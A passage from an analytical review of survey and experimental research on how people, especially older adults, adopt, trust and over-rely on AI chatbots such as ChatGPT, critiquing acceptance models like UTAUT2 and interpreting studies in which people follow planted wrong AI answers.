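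The negative coefficient in Pakistan is stranger, because taken literally it means that students with a stronger habit are less inclined to use ChatGPT. That could be true of students who feel they use it too much and want to cut down. The study did find that academic integrity changed the link between intention and use, which suggests that some students had scruples about using it. But a negative coefficient can also appear when two predictors measure nearly the same thing. One may get a large positive coefficient, and the other a negative one that offsets the excess. The Pakistani model included an additional predictor, confidence in one's ability to use ChatGPT, which makes such overlap more likely. The simple correlation between habit and intention would help to distinguish these explanations. If it is positive, students with stronger habits did plan to use ChatGPT more, and the negative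 sign comes from including the other predictors in the model.

### Trust and perceived risk as extra predictors

Many researchers think UTAUT2's seven predictors leave out something relevant to a product that gives advice, so they add trust. They write a few survey items about whether the assistant is reliable and honest, average the answers, and treat the average as a predictor of intention to use the assistant, use, or both.

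Choudhury and Shamszare (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use of ChatGPT*, tested trust without the UTAUT2 predictors. In February and March 2023 they surveyed 607 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. The seven trust items, rated on a four-point scale, included whether ChatGPT is competent and transparent, and whether it will be honest and avoid causing harm. Trust predicted intention to use ChatGPT with a coefficient of 0.711 and explained 50.5 percent of the variance in intention. The direct effect of trust on use was 0.221 and the effect of intention on use was 0.114, so the total effect of trust on use was 0.221 + (0.711 × 0.114), or 0.30. Together, trust and intention explained only 9.8 percent of the variance in use. The link between intention and use is evidently weak outside health technology too.

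The 0.711 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures of trust and intention overlap. Choudhury and Shamszare define trust as willingness to take chances on ChatGPT's recommendations, and one of their three items for intention is "I am willing to take decisions based on the recommendations provided by ChatGPT". Trust and intention scored 0.896 on a standard index of how distinct two scales are, where 1 means they can't be told apart and researchers usually want less than 0.9.

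That item is about as close as any of these surveys comes to measuring reliance. But it concerns willingness in general, and a sensible answer would depend on the recommendation. Joan might agree if she were thinking of recipes but disagree if she were thinking of pills.

Choudhury and Shamszare begin by warning that blind trust in ChatGPT can have severe consequences and that too little trust leads people to miss its benefits. Their model can't represent either problem. It has the form:

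Intention = (0.711 × trust) + remainder

The model is linear, so a one-unit rise in trust goes with the same rise in intention whether it takes a person from suspicion to moderate confidence or from high confidence to blind faith. Fitting a curve instead could show that use levels off among the most trusting people, but not whether their trust is justified. Testing that would require measuring how reliable the assistant is on the questions each person asks, and including an outcome that gets worse when trust exceeds that reliability. Someone who strongly agreed with all seven trust items in early 2023, including the one about ChatGPT never causing harm, would have trusted it far too much. Because the only outcomes are intention and use, that person would be the ideal adopter in the model.

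Some statistical models build in a similar assumption. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) uses ratings of how enjoyable, easy and affordable technologies are to predict whether people own them. It constrains the coefficients for acceptance to be zero or higher, so greater acceptance can never lower predicted ownership. That constraint is reasonable for ownership but would be less reasonable for the quality of people's decisions.

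Perceived risk could in principle supply the missing caution. Choudhury and Shamszare (2024), in *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust in ChatGPT*, measured it with a single item on how the benefits compare with the potential risks, apparently using the same 607 respondents. People who rated that balance more favourably trusted ChatGPT more. But on a single item like this, someone who thinks the risks and benefits are both large gets the same score as someone who thinks both are trivial. The first person has a reason to use the assistant and check its answers, as Joan does, while the second has little reason to do either.

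Trust was also the outcome in this model, with performance expectancy among its causes, whereas in the 2023 model trust was the cause. Both could be true, since people may well trust a tool because it's useful and then use it more because they trust it. A survey taken at one time can't show which way the influence runs, so the direction of each effect in the models comes from the researchers' theory.

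### What the surveys record

These surveys measure what people believe about an assistant, how much they enjoy it, whether they plan to use it and, in some cases, how often they say they use it. They don't record whether the assistant's answers were right, or whether people accepted them or checked them first, so their coefficients don't estimate over-reliance or under-reliance.

In the German study, Conrad and Nuebel expected conscientious students to use ChatGPT more carefully and reflectively. But they measured use with a single question about frequency, from "never" to "several times a day", and conscientiousness didn't predict the answers. Careful students may have used ChatGPT as often as careless ones but in a different way. Conrad and Nuebel also conclude that students' readiness to use ChatGPT reflects expected benefits and enjoyment "rather than the avoidance of effort", partly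 because effort expectancy wasn't significant. But effort expectancy is about whether ChatGPT is easy to learn and use. A student who hands over an entire history essay to avoid writing it could rate ChatGPT as either easy or hard to use.

In the Italian interviews, developers described concerns that a questionnaire of this kind can miss. Of the 12 interviewed, 11 mentioned unreliable results and nine mentioned over-reliance. Many said they double-checked what the AI gave them. Calefato and colleagues assigned both concerns to effort expectancy, presumably because checking takes effort and no other UTAUT2 construct fits better. But the items for effort expectancy don't mention checking, and developers in the larger survey rated the tools as easy to use, with an average of 4.01 out of 5.

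As in Hong Kong, these surveys include hardly anyone who rejects the technology. The Turkish and American surveys admitted only existing users. Calefato and colleagues briefly asked seven people who had never used AI tools professionally what had stopped them, then excluded them. Of the 27 developers in the first Apuliasoft survey, five had tried AI but didn't use it at work. One had found that the time saved never made up for the time spent debugging, and another preferred a programmers' forum where he could compare several answers. Whether these are good reasons depends on the work. The German survey is the exception. Fourteen percent of its respondents never used ChatGPT for school, but nobody asked them whether they had given up on it after a wrong answer.

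Most of the respondents are also young. Researchers have surveyed older adults separately.

### One questionnaire, similar words

Critics of this kind of research have three complaints about method. One, which Straub and Burton-Jones raised in 2007, is that the supposed causes and effects are measured with the same questionnaire. Küçük and Çalışkan, and Calefato and colleagues, tested for the resulting bias by checking whether a single underlying factor accounted for more than half the variance in all the answers. Both studies passed, with 44 percent in Turkey and 40 percent in Italy. But half is a generous limit, and a factor of that size could still reflect a general attitude. When Calefato and colleagues grouped the items statistically, without assigning them to scales in advance, the developers' answers on usefulness, enjoyment and intention all fell into one group, though later checks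 suggested that the scales were distinct enough to use.

Critics also object that the surveys rely on self-reported use. Students may misremember how often they opened ChatGPT, or understate it if they think their school disapproves. In the German study, habit predicted use with a coefficient of 0.29. As in Hong Kong, part of that association may arise because frequent users report the same behavior in answer to both the habit questions and the use questions.

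One criticism of these surveys is that their results may partly reflect the wording of the questions. Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tried to reproduce the technology acceptance model without survey responses. They took about 85,000 articles from the business press and 163,000 from general newspapers, all published between 1998 and 2007 and unrelated to the questionnaire, and recorded which words tended to appear in the same articles or alongside similar words. From this they calculated how close each item in the acceptance questionnaire was to every other item, and analysed those figures as if they were people's answers. The items grouped into the expected scales, and the scales were partly related to one another as the theory predicts. Apparently English usage already connects words about usefulness, ease and intention in roughly the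 pattern that researchers had been finding in surveys.

Later work has found the same thing elsewhere, to varying degrees. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper introducing software for analysing questionnaires without respondents, describes research on organisational surveys in which similarity of meaning explained 47 to 79 percent of the variance in the correlations between items. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports a figure of 40 percent for a questionnaire about automated vehicles. In *Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language*, Gefen, Fresneda and Larsen (2020) recovered known associations of trust and distrust from text alone. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) points out that the correlations researchers cite as proof that a scale is valid may come partly from its wording.

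There is a good defense of the surveys, and much of it comes from Gefen and Larsen, who presented their result as praise for the method. The items within a scale are supposed to mean nearly the same thing, and the developer of the original questionnaire had people sort them into groups by meaning before he collected any data. If newspaper text produces the same groups, he designed the scales well. Real answers also fitted the model significantly better than the newspaper figures did, so respondents added something that the language alone did not. Gefen and Larsen showed how to control statistically for closeness of wording, and part of the model still held when they did.

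*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the computed contrast between a questionnaire's groups of items remained after researchers paraphrased the items while preserving their meaning, though only 24 percent remained for one construct. Most of the contrast therefore came from what the items meant, not from repeated phrases.

This supports the scales more than the links between them. Two items about usefulness should get similar answers. But the link from usefulness to intention is supposed to be a finding about people. If "ChatGPT is helpful for school" and "I intend to continue using ChatGPT for school" are already close in meaning, part of the coefficient comes from that overlap. The test for a single dominant factor wouldn't detect this, because similar wording produces several distinct groups of answers, just as a sound questionnaire does.

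Still, shared wording can explain only why answers correlate, not why one person rates an assistant five for usefulness and another rates it two. That difference might well predict which of them will still be using it next year. Researchers could test this by comparing the scores with the assistant's usage logs, which share no wording with the questionnaire.

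## Surveys of older adults who take up or refuse AI assistants

Older Americans are taking up AI quickly, though most still don't use an assistant such as ChatGPT. According to AARP, an organisation for Americans aged 50 and over, 9 percent of that age group used generative AI in 2023 and 18 percent in 2024. In an online AARP survey in September and October 2025, the figure was 30 percent, but only 19 percent used a platform such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Another 21 percent were interested in using one, and 59 percent were not.

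These figures depend heavily on what counts as AI. The University of Michigan's *Older adults and AI* reports a much higher figure: in February 2025, 55 percent of people aged 50 and over had ever used AI that they spoke or typed to. That wording seems to include anyone who has ever asked a smart speaker about the weather. Use also falls with age. In another AARP survey, 47 percent of people in their fifties knew about and used AI and chatbots, but only 25 percent of those over 70 did, so an average for everyone over 50 is probably too high for people of Joan and Peter's age.

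In February and March 2024, researchers on the National Poll on Healthy Aging questioned 3,379 people aged 50 to 101, online or by phone. Seventy-four percent said they would have little or no trust in health information generated by AI: 35 percent would have none at all, and 39 percent "not very much". One percent would find it very trustworthy. By comparison, 71 percent rated pharmacists as very trustworthy, though only people who had recently got health information from somebody in person answered that question.

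A year later, the National Poll on Healthy Aging found that 46 percent had little or no trust in AI-generated information. Unlike the earlier question, this one wasn't limited to health, so the 28-point difference doesn't measure a fall in distrust.

The 2024 question in the National Poll on Healthy Aging was also hypothetical, since it was about how much people "would" trust such information. Even in February 2025 only 14 percent had used AI to get health information, so most respondents in 2024 had presumably never tried what they were judging. Assistants have improved a great deal since early 2024, so someone whose distrust was well calibrated then may be too distrustful now if they haven't reassessed them.

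### People who won't use an assistant

Suppose Joan and Peter have another neighbour, Margaret, who refuses to use an assistant at all. She receives no answers to accept or reject, so her under-reliance and over-reliance rates are both zero divided by zero, and her refusal can't be counted as either. How much she loses by refusing depends on what she does instead. She may lose nothing if she rings the pharmacist about her pills, but she could lose a lot if she has nobody to ask and guesses.

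Margaret's reasons may have little to do with whether the answers are right. About half of the older adults who hesitate over new technology told AARP that their main concerns were trust, privacy and data security, especially with AI tools. Margaret could believe that an assistant is nearly always right and still not want to tell it about her heart condition. *Interacting with chatbots later in life* adds that some people think they are too old to learn, and that failed attempts with earlier devices make them feel more helpless. UTAUT2 can represent this second reason as low effort expectancy, but it has no predictor for privacy, and its price value predictor covers only money.

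In its 2024 survey, AARP found that people who had tried AI saw more potential in it than people who hadn't. Trying AI may have made them more hopeful about it, or perhaps only people who were already hopeful tried it. A lesson in using AI will change the minds of older adults who doubt its usefulness only if the first explanation is at least partly right.

### A model of acceptance for older people

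UTAUT2 treats age as a moderator of its other predictors. Chen and Chan's 2014 senior technology acceptance model instead adds factors that often change with age, including health, memory and concentration, physical ability, social relationships and satisfaction with life. It also adds people's confidence with technology, their anxiety about it and the help available to them, and it keeps usefulness and ease of use from the technology acceptance model. When Chen and Chan tested the model on older people in Hong Kong, the added factors predicted use better than beliefs about usefulness and ease of use did.

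Joan and Peter are both in their seventies, so UTAUT2's age terms treat them alike. If Peter has arthritis and tires quickly while Joan is fit, the senior model can make different predictions for them.

Anxiety in this model means unease about using the technology, such as a fear of pressing the wrong button, rather than doubt about its answers. Peter could get over his nerves about the tablet computer and then believe everything he reads on it, so a course that reduces anxiety might increase use without improving calibration. Anxiety also may not be a good predictor of who uses chatbots. *Understanding older adults' acceptance of Chatbots in healthcare delivery* describes a survey of 428 Chinese people aged 60 and over in which technology anxiety had no significant effect on use, although people's view of their own physical condition did predict it.

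### Ami Chat

Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* describes how researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design used the senior model to study Ami Chat, a companion chatbot they had built for older people. Users talk to the chatbot instead of typing, and it appears as a cartoon Singaporean woman who replies in short, colloquial phrases. The researchers invited 140 people aged 60 to 89, all living in the community, to try it, then asked about their attitudes and whether they intended to use a social chatbot in daily life.

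The researchers added three measures to the senior model. Anthropomorphism is how human-like the chatbot seems, authenticity is how genuine and responsive it feels, and social interaction intensity is how closely the exchange resembles a conversation with a friend. The senior model explained 26 percent of the variance in intention, and the new measures explained another 27 percent.

The senior model's 26 percent includes any variation that both sets of predictors explain, such as any overlap between feeling confident with the chatbot and feeling close to it. The further 27 percent is only what the three social measures add, so they might explain considerably more on their own.

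People were most inclined to use the chatbot when they felt confident and supported in using it, when it seemed authentic, and when the conversation felt close. But among people who felt equally close to the chatbot, those who found it more human-like were less inclined to use it. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) omits the condition of equal closeness, which changes the meaning of the result.

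The laboratory's smaller pilot helps to show why. Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, had 32 people aged 66 to 85 talk with Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. Leaving aside any other predictors, their coefficients give:

Intention = (1.30 × interaction) − (0.65 × human-likeness) + remainder

If two people rate their interaction with the chatbot equally but one finds it one unit more human-like, the equation predicts that her intention to use it will be 0.65 lower than the other person's. But people who find a chatbot more human-like may well feel closer to it too. If she also rates the interaction one unit higher, her predicted intention is 0.65 higher (1.30 − 0.65), and if she rates it half a unit higher, the two effects cancel. Making the chatbot less human-like could therefore raise or lower uptake, depending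 on how the change affected the conversation. The coefficients are very uncertain because the sample had only 32 people and the two ratings probably overlap.

This may also explain why Rüth and Eifler (2026) found what looks like the opposite. In their experiment, potential users rated their intention to use social chatbots slightly higher when the chatbots were more human-like. A more human appearance may also make people feel closer to a chatbot, and an experiment that changes the appearance measures both effects together. Their study wasn't specifically about older people, so age could be part of the difference.

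In the larger Singapore study, people who rated their own health lower had a stronger intention to use the chatbot. The pattern came mainly from people who had difficulty concentrating or were less satisfied with life. Yow Wei Quin, who led the research, suggests that such people may be more motivated to look for conversation or support. It is a little worrying that some of the people most drawn to a companion chatbot may find it hardest to follow a long answer and notice what is wrong with it. The study didn't test this directly, since it measured first impressions after a single session. The researchers plan to study use of the chatbot, since renamed Ami-Go, over a longer period and in everyday settings.

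### Trust, family and satisfaction

On first reading, a survey in northern China suggests that older people take little notice of what others think about AI. In *Factors influencing older adults’ adoption of AI voice assistants*, Li and Wei (2025) surveyed 413 people aged 60 and over from two retirement communities in Shanxi province. They added trust and the quality of people's experience with the assistant to the original UTAUT.

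| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Facilitating conditions to intention | 0.27 |
| Trust to intention | 0.23 |
| Performance expectancy to intention | 0.23 |
| Social influence to intention | 0.10, not significant |
| Social influence to trust | 0.45 |

Li and Wei conclude that older adults are more likely to go by their own experience than by encouragement from others, but their coefficients can be read differently. Social influence is strongly linked to trust, and trust predicts intention, so the indirect effect is 0.45 × 0.23, or about 0.10. Adding the direct link, which is uncertain, gives about 0.20, close to the figure for performance expectancy. If Peter's son strongly recommends the assistant, Peter may come to trust it and then start using it. That would still be social influence, and it could contribute to over-reliance, because the son's good experience with train times doesn't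 show how well the assistant answers questions about pills.

Social influence also predicted intention directly in the survey of 428 older people about health chatbots, so findings on the direct link differ even between two Chinese samples.

Li and Wei's trust score combines items on whether the assistant answers accurately, protects privacy, and is friendly, caring and patient. A person who expects excellent answers but worries about leaks could get the same middling score as one who finds the assistant charming but inaccurate. The "intention" score is also broad. Its four items are about whether voice assistants are a good idea, convenient, valuable and able to replace human services, and none is about a plan to use one. Trust in this survey therefore predicted something closer to approval of voice assistants than to an intention to use them.

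The result for effort expectancy is hard to interpret. Its coefficient was −0.145, but the published items describe ease ("Using the AI voice assistant is not a challenge for me"). Taken literally, this means that people who found the assistant easier to use approved of it less. Li and Wei treat a high score as meaning difficulty, which would make sense if they had reversed the scale before the analysis, but they don't mention doing so. The average score of 2.74 out of 5 could therefore mean that these people found voice assistants either fairly easy or fairly hard.

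Al-Somali (2025), in *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare*, surveyed 158 people aged 60 and over in Saudi Arabia to study what keeps people using a health chatbot. The study combined UTAUT2 with expectation confirmation theory, which holds that people are satisfied with a product and keep using it when it meets their expectations. Satisfaction was higher among people who found the chatbots useful, easy and enjoyable, who had the resources to use them, and whose expectations had been met. Perceived security predicted both satisfaction and the intention to keep using the chatbots. Satisfaction was linked to that intention partly through how human the chatbots seemed.

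Confirmation is closer to learning from experience than any of UTAUT2's own predictors, but it may not make trust better calibrated, because people can compare their expectations only with what they notice. If a chatbot wrongly tells Peter that his two pills are safe to take together, and he feels fine the next morning, it has met his expectations. On this theory, he will be satisfied and keep asking it about medicines.

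### Are older people reluctant or credulous?

Surveys that compare ages give only limited support to the common assumption that older people are reluctant to use new technology. In *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?*, Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn (2026) surveyed 1,629 clinicians, patients and members of the American public about therapy from an AI chatbot or an AI avatar, using a questionnaire based on UTAUT to measure acceptance. Acceptance rose slightly with age, with correlations of 0.13 for the chatbot and 0.17 for the avatar.

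Age explained about 2 percent of the variance in acceptance of the chatbot (the square of the correlation between the two). Positive attitudes to AI in general, which had a correlation of 0.44 with acceptance, explained about 19 percent. Average acceptance was 2.92 on a five-point scale, just below neutral, so it might be fairer to say that older people were slightly less sceptical.

Few of the respondents were old. The average age was 37 among the clinicians, 38 among the patients and 46 among the public, and all belonged to a paid online survey panel. An eighty-year-old on such a panel is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age. The public sample was older and more favourable than the other two groups, so some of the correlation may reflect a difference between groups instead of an effect of age.

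Among people who already use chatbots, the generations look fairly similar. For *ChatGPT across generations*, Ju, Stewart and Park surveyed 323 American users in the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between generations in trust or in the intention to keep using chatbots. They describe the Baby Boomers as enthusiastic, partly because Boomers rated the chatbots' conversational ability highest. Yet Boomers also had the lowest average trust (3.20 out of 5, against 3.53 for Millennials) and the lowest average intention to continue. Only 48 Boomers took part, none older than 64, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

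These results are compatible with AARP's finding that people over 70 use AI much less than people in their fifties. Age seems to make more difference to whether people start than to what users think afterwards. A survey of only users, like the 2012 one in Hong Kong, would miss most of the reluctance.

There is less survey evidence about credulity. In the National Poll on Healthy Aging, people with less education or lower incomes were less confident that they could spot medical misinformation, and also less likely to say they would trust health information from AI. One would expect the opposite if the people least able to detect errors were generally the most trusting. But the question was hypothetical, and a respondent who says she would never trust AI might still follow a fluent answer late at night, when the pharmacy is shut. Experiments that record how older people respond to an AI's arguments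 are a better test.

### Who is missing from the samples

Most of these samples leave out the people likely to be most vulnerable to a wrong answer. Medical staff examined Li and Wei's participants before the survey and excluded anyone with severe neurological, heart or lung disease, complications of diabetes or kidney failure. People with those conditions often take several medicines, so they have more reason than most to ask whether two pills are safe together. The Singapore researchers recruited people living in the community, which leaves out nursing home residents.

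Participants in the National Poll on Healthy Aging rated their own memory. Thirty-five percent of those who called it fair or poor had little or no confidence that they could spot medical misinformation, compared with 20 percent of all participants. The published results break down trust in AI by gender, education, income and recent health care, but not by memory. People with serious memory problems may be unable to say how often they use an assistant or whether they check its answers, so a longer questionnaire wouldn't help much. Researchers would have to watch them use an assistant, or ask someone who has seen them do so.

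An online survey like AARP's also reaches few people who are offline, so its 30 percent may be too high for the whole age group. The Michigan researchers also surveyed people by phone, and 18 percent of their respondents never went online to look up health information (24 percent of those over 65). Li and Wei had trained volunteers explain the questions to 15 participants who couldn't read, whom a standard web survey would have lost. For AgeTech Collaborative from AARP's *AI and Independence* (2026), 19 people over 50 kept online diaries for three days and 12 gave interviews. In the interviews, researchers guided those who rated their own skills as low through a task with AI. Nineteen people are too few to estimate how common anything is, but watching a beginner use AI can reveal problems that a rating of "ease" would hide.

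The surveys also treat each respondent as someone who uses an assistant alone or not at all. Li and Wei asked whether family, friends or community staff helped, but not who checked the assistant's answers. They counted this help as a facilitating condition, which predicts adoption.

Suppose Margaret's granddaughter asks an AI assistant about Margaret's pills and reads the reply aloud. Margaret may take the pills on its advice, yet she would still tell a pollster that she has never used AI. In the 2025 National Poll on Healthy Aging, 92 percent of older adults wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI, but Margaret will know only if her granddaughter tells her. Help from a relative can also make an assistant safer. Peter may report high trust in the assistant on a questionnaire, but that trust may do him little harm if his daughter rings the pharmacist whenever he mentions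 new advice about his medicines.

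## Experiments in which people follow AI advice

A questionnaire about trust can't show whether people act on an AI assistant's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a randomised trial with 2,302 British adults, recruited online to represent the population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group.

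Their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's straight after the conversation, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow more advice and feel better anyway.

Following advice is over-reliance only if the advice is wrong. In the trial, a second model screened every reply and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The trial didn't test whether technical advice was accurate, so we don't know how many answers were wrong and can't calculate an over-reliance rate.

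Luettgau and colleagues were concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, which they read as a sign of poor calibration. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had followed the advice. But calibrated trust should vary with how reliable the advice is, and the high-stakes advice may have been just as good as the rest. People should check advice more when the stakes are higher, and the share who followed it doesn't show how many checked it first.

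As UTAUT2 would predict, people who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users also followed the advice more often. But the follow-up relied on self-reports, and people who had said they would follow the advice may have been reluctant to admit that they hadn't.

### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

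To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, and the easiest way is to plant wrong answers themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person worked through seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

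Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the assistant and 121 worked alone. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of the right answers and 79.8 percent of the wrong ones.

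The table shows how often people followed the assistant in all three experiments, counting only the puzzles on which they opened the chat. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between how often they followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones. It would be 100 for someone who followed every right answer and no wrong ones, and zero for someone like Walter, who decides by mood whether to follow the advice.

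| Experiment | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still directs the rest. Access to the assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access were on average 77 percent confident in their answers, compared with 65 percent for those working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

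The figure of 79.8 percent overstates the harm the assistant did, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer without it. People working alone solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles. When the assistant was set to be wrong, accuracy was 14.3 points lower, at 31.5 percent, but that average includes puzzles on which nobody opened the chat. If the assistant affected only the 52.8 percent of puzzles on which people consulted it, it led them to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right in about 27 of every 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People accepted the wrong answer in about 80 of every 100 consultations, so in most of the other 53 they would probably have been wrong anyway.

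Access to the assistant actually raised people's scores overall. When it was set to be right, accuracy was 71.0 percent. If it had been right on a share *p* of the puzzles, and people had used it in the same way, then:

Accuracy = 31.5 + (39.5 × *p*)

This equals 45.8, the score of people working alone, when *p* is about 0.36. So on these puzzles, heavy users would score higher than people working alone if the assistant was right more than about 36 percent of the time. In the experiment, *p* was about one half, and heavy users averaged 51 percent.

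But that break-even point depends on what people would do without the assistant. The puzzles are designed to fool people, so almost any help is worth having. If Peter could instead ask a pharmacist who is nearly always right about pills, the assistant would have to be nearly always right too to be worth following.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the average person's odds of following a wrong answer. If the average person follows 80 percent of them (odds of 4 to 1), the more trusting person follows about 93 percent (14 to 1). More trusting people also opened the chat more often. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of the research for managers, warns that the risk is greatest where the people most eager to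 use AI are also the least likely to question it.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that something close to an adoption model can predict over-reliance. Trust, a common addition to UTAUT2, was associated with both more use and more errors. But participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so some may have trusted the assistant more because they had just followed it seven times and noticed nothing wrong.

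### Answers in place of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how advice from an AI assistant affects people's willingness to admit that they don't know something. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated one. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and an AI model that answered almost all the questions incorrectly.

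In one experiment with 310 people, those without the assistant declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3 percent. When the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, the share of questions declined also fell, from 35 percent to 1 percent. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 28 percent to 10 percent with the assistant, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

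Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, people's willingness to answer can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was unreliable. Someone whose assistant is usually right about films might reasonably believe it about the turtle, and stronger models did often answer these questions correctly. The experiments also didn't include correct advice for comparison, so they can't show whether people would have believed correct answers more readily.

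These experiments show how an assistant's wrong answer can stop someone from looking further. In some of them, people earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made money on average only if they were more than 50 percent likely to be right. People with the assistant and money at stake had an average confidence of 74, and if they meant that as a probability, it made sense to answer. Their mistake was believing the assistant, which left them no reason to say "I don't know".

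### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't require people to be gullible. As Pitts, Rani and colleagues summarise it in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), people make an unconscious calculation when they receive an answer, and accept it uncritically when the effort of verifying it outweighs the value they see in doing so. A simple version, which assumes that a check always finds the error, is that a person checks when:

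(perceived chance that the answer is wrong) × (cost of acting on a wrong answer) > cost of checking

To take some invented numbers, suppose Peter would give up 50 hours (3,000 minutes) to avoid the illness the wrong pills would cause, and that ringing the pharmacist takes ten minutes. If he thinks the assistant is wrong about medicines once in a thousand answers, checking is worth three minutes to him (0.001 × 3,000), so he doesn't ring. If he thinks it is wrong once in a hundred, checking is worth 30 minutes, so he rings. Peter can therefore care about his health as much as Joan does and still not check, because he thinks the assistant makes fewer mistakes than she thinks it does. Neither of them would check a bus time, and that would be reasonable.

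This inequality doesn't include effort expectancy, which in UTAUT2 measures the effort of learning and using the assistant. It depends instead on the effort of checking whether the assistant's answer is true. Peter needs ten seconds to ask about his pills and ten minutes to check the answer by phone. Making the assistant easier to use changes only the ten seconds, and it may make checking feel more burdensome by comparison. When he looked things up in a medical encyclopaedia, a ten-minute call added a little to a long job, but now the call takes sixty times as long as asking the question. A person who rates an assistant as very easy to use might therefore check every answer or none.

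Rewards should make people check more, and in Shaw and Nave's third experiment they probably did. The researchers paid one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't just become suspicious. But because they received both rewards and feedback, we can't tell which made the difference. Feedback could have worked by raising people's estimate of how often the assistant was wrong, which is the first term of the inequality.

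The film experiments tested the effect of money without feedback. With money at stake, people consulted the assistant slightly less (on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, in one experiment), and their accuracy when using it rose from 10 to 17 percent. This fits the cost-benefit account, though the effect was modest and the sums were small.

Shaw and Nave's results on time pressure fit less well with the idea that people accept more wrong answers when checking is harder. Participants followed 72.3 percent of wrong answers with a 30-second limit and 74.6 percent without it, a difference too small to mean much. With the limit, they also opened the chat slightly less often. One explanation is that the deadline made the assistant harder to use as well as harder to check.

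The UK trial also fits the account poorly, because people followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice. People's stated plans might have suggested otherwise. In a master's thesis, *Effects of Individual Differences in Personality Traits and Self-Concept of Abilities* (2024), Provine asked 231 working adults whether they would use AI in 22 imagined situations, and they were much less inclined to when they would be personally liable for its errors. The two studies covered different people and decisions, and following advice isn't the same as failing to check it. Still, the results may differ partly because it is easier to imagine being careful than to spend ten minutes checking.

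*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the more direct evidence for the account. People engaged with an AI's explanations selectively, depending on how hard the task seemed and how much they stood to gain, and explanations that were easy to digest reduced over-reliance. Researchers can test the account only by changing the effort or benefit of checking and seeing whether people's checking changes with it. Otherwise, an "unconscious calculation" could explain any result after the fact, since one could always say that people checked only when it was worth it to them.

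People also differ in how much they dislike making decisions. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), Mei, Pang and colleagues asked 810 volunteers, who could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation, to sort facts about food from myths. People who tend to leave decisions to others ("I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me") looked at the verdict more often and spent less time on the explanation, while those who tend to gather information carefully before deciding spent more time on it.

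Mei and colleagues conclude that people who pass decisions on to an AI are more susceptible to its misinformation. That is plausible, but reading time is only a rough measure of scrutiny, since someone who already knows the answer may not need to read for long. Their result is more useful as a warning about measures of use, because someone who makes many requests might want more information or might want to stop thinking about the question.

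### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

Tully, Longoni and Appel reported in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy tend to be more receptive to AI. UTAUT2 would lead us to expect the opposite. People who understand AI presumably find assistants easier to use, much as people in Provine's survey who rated their own abilities more highly expected AI to take less effort, and in UTAUT2 greater ease goes with greater intention to use them.

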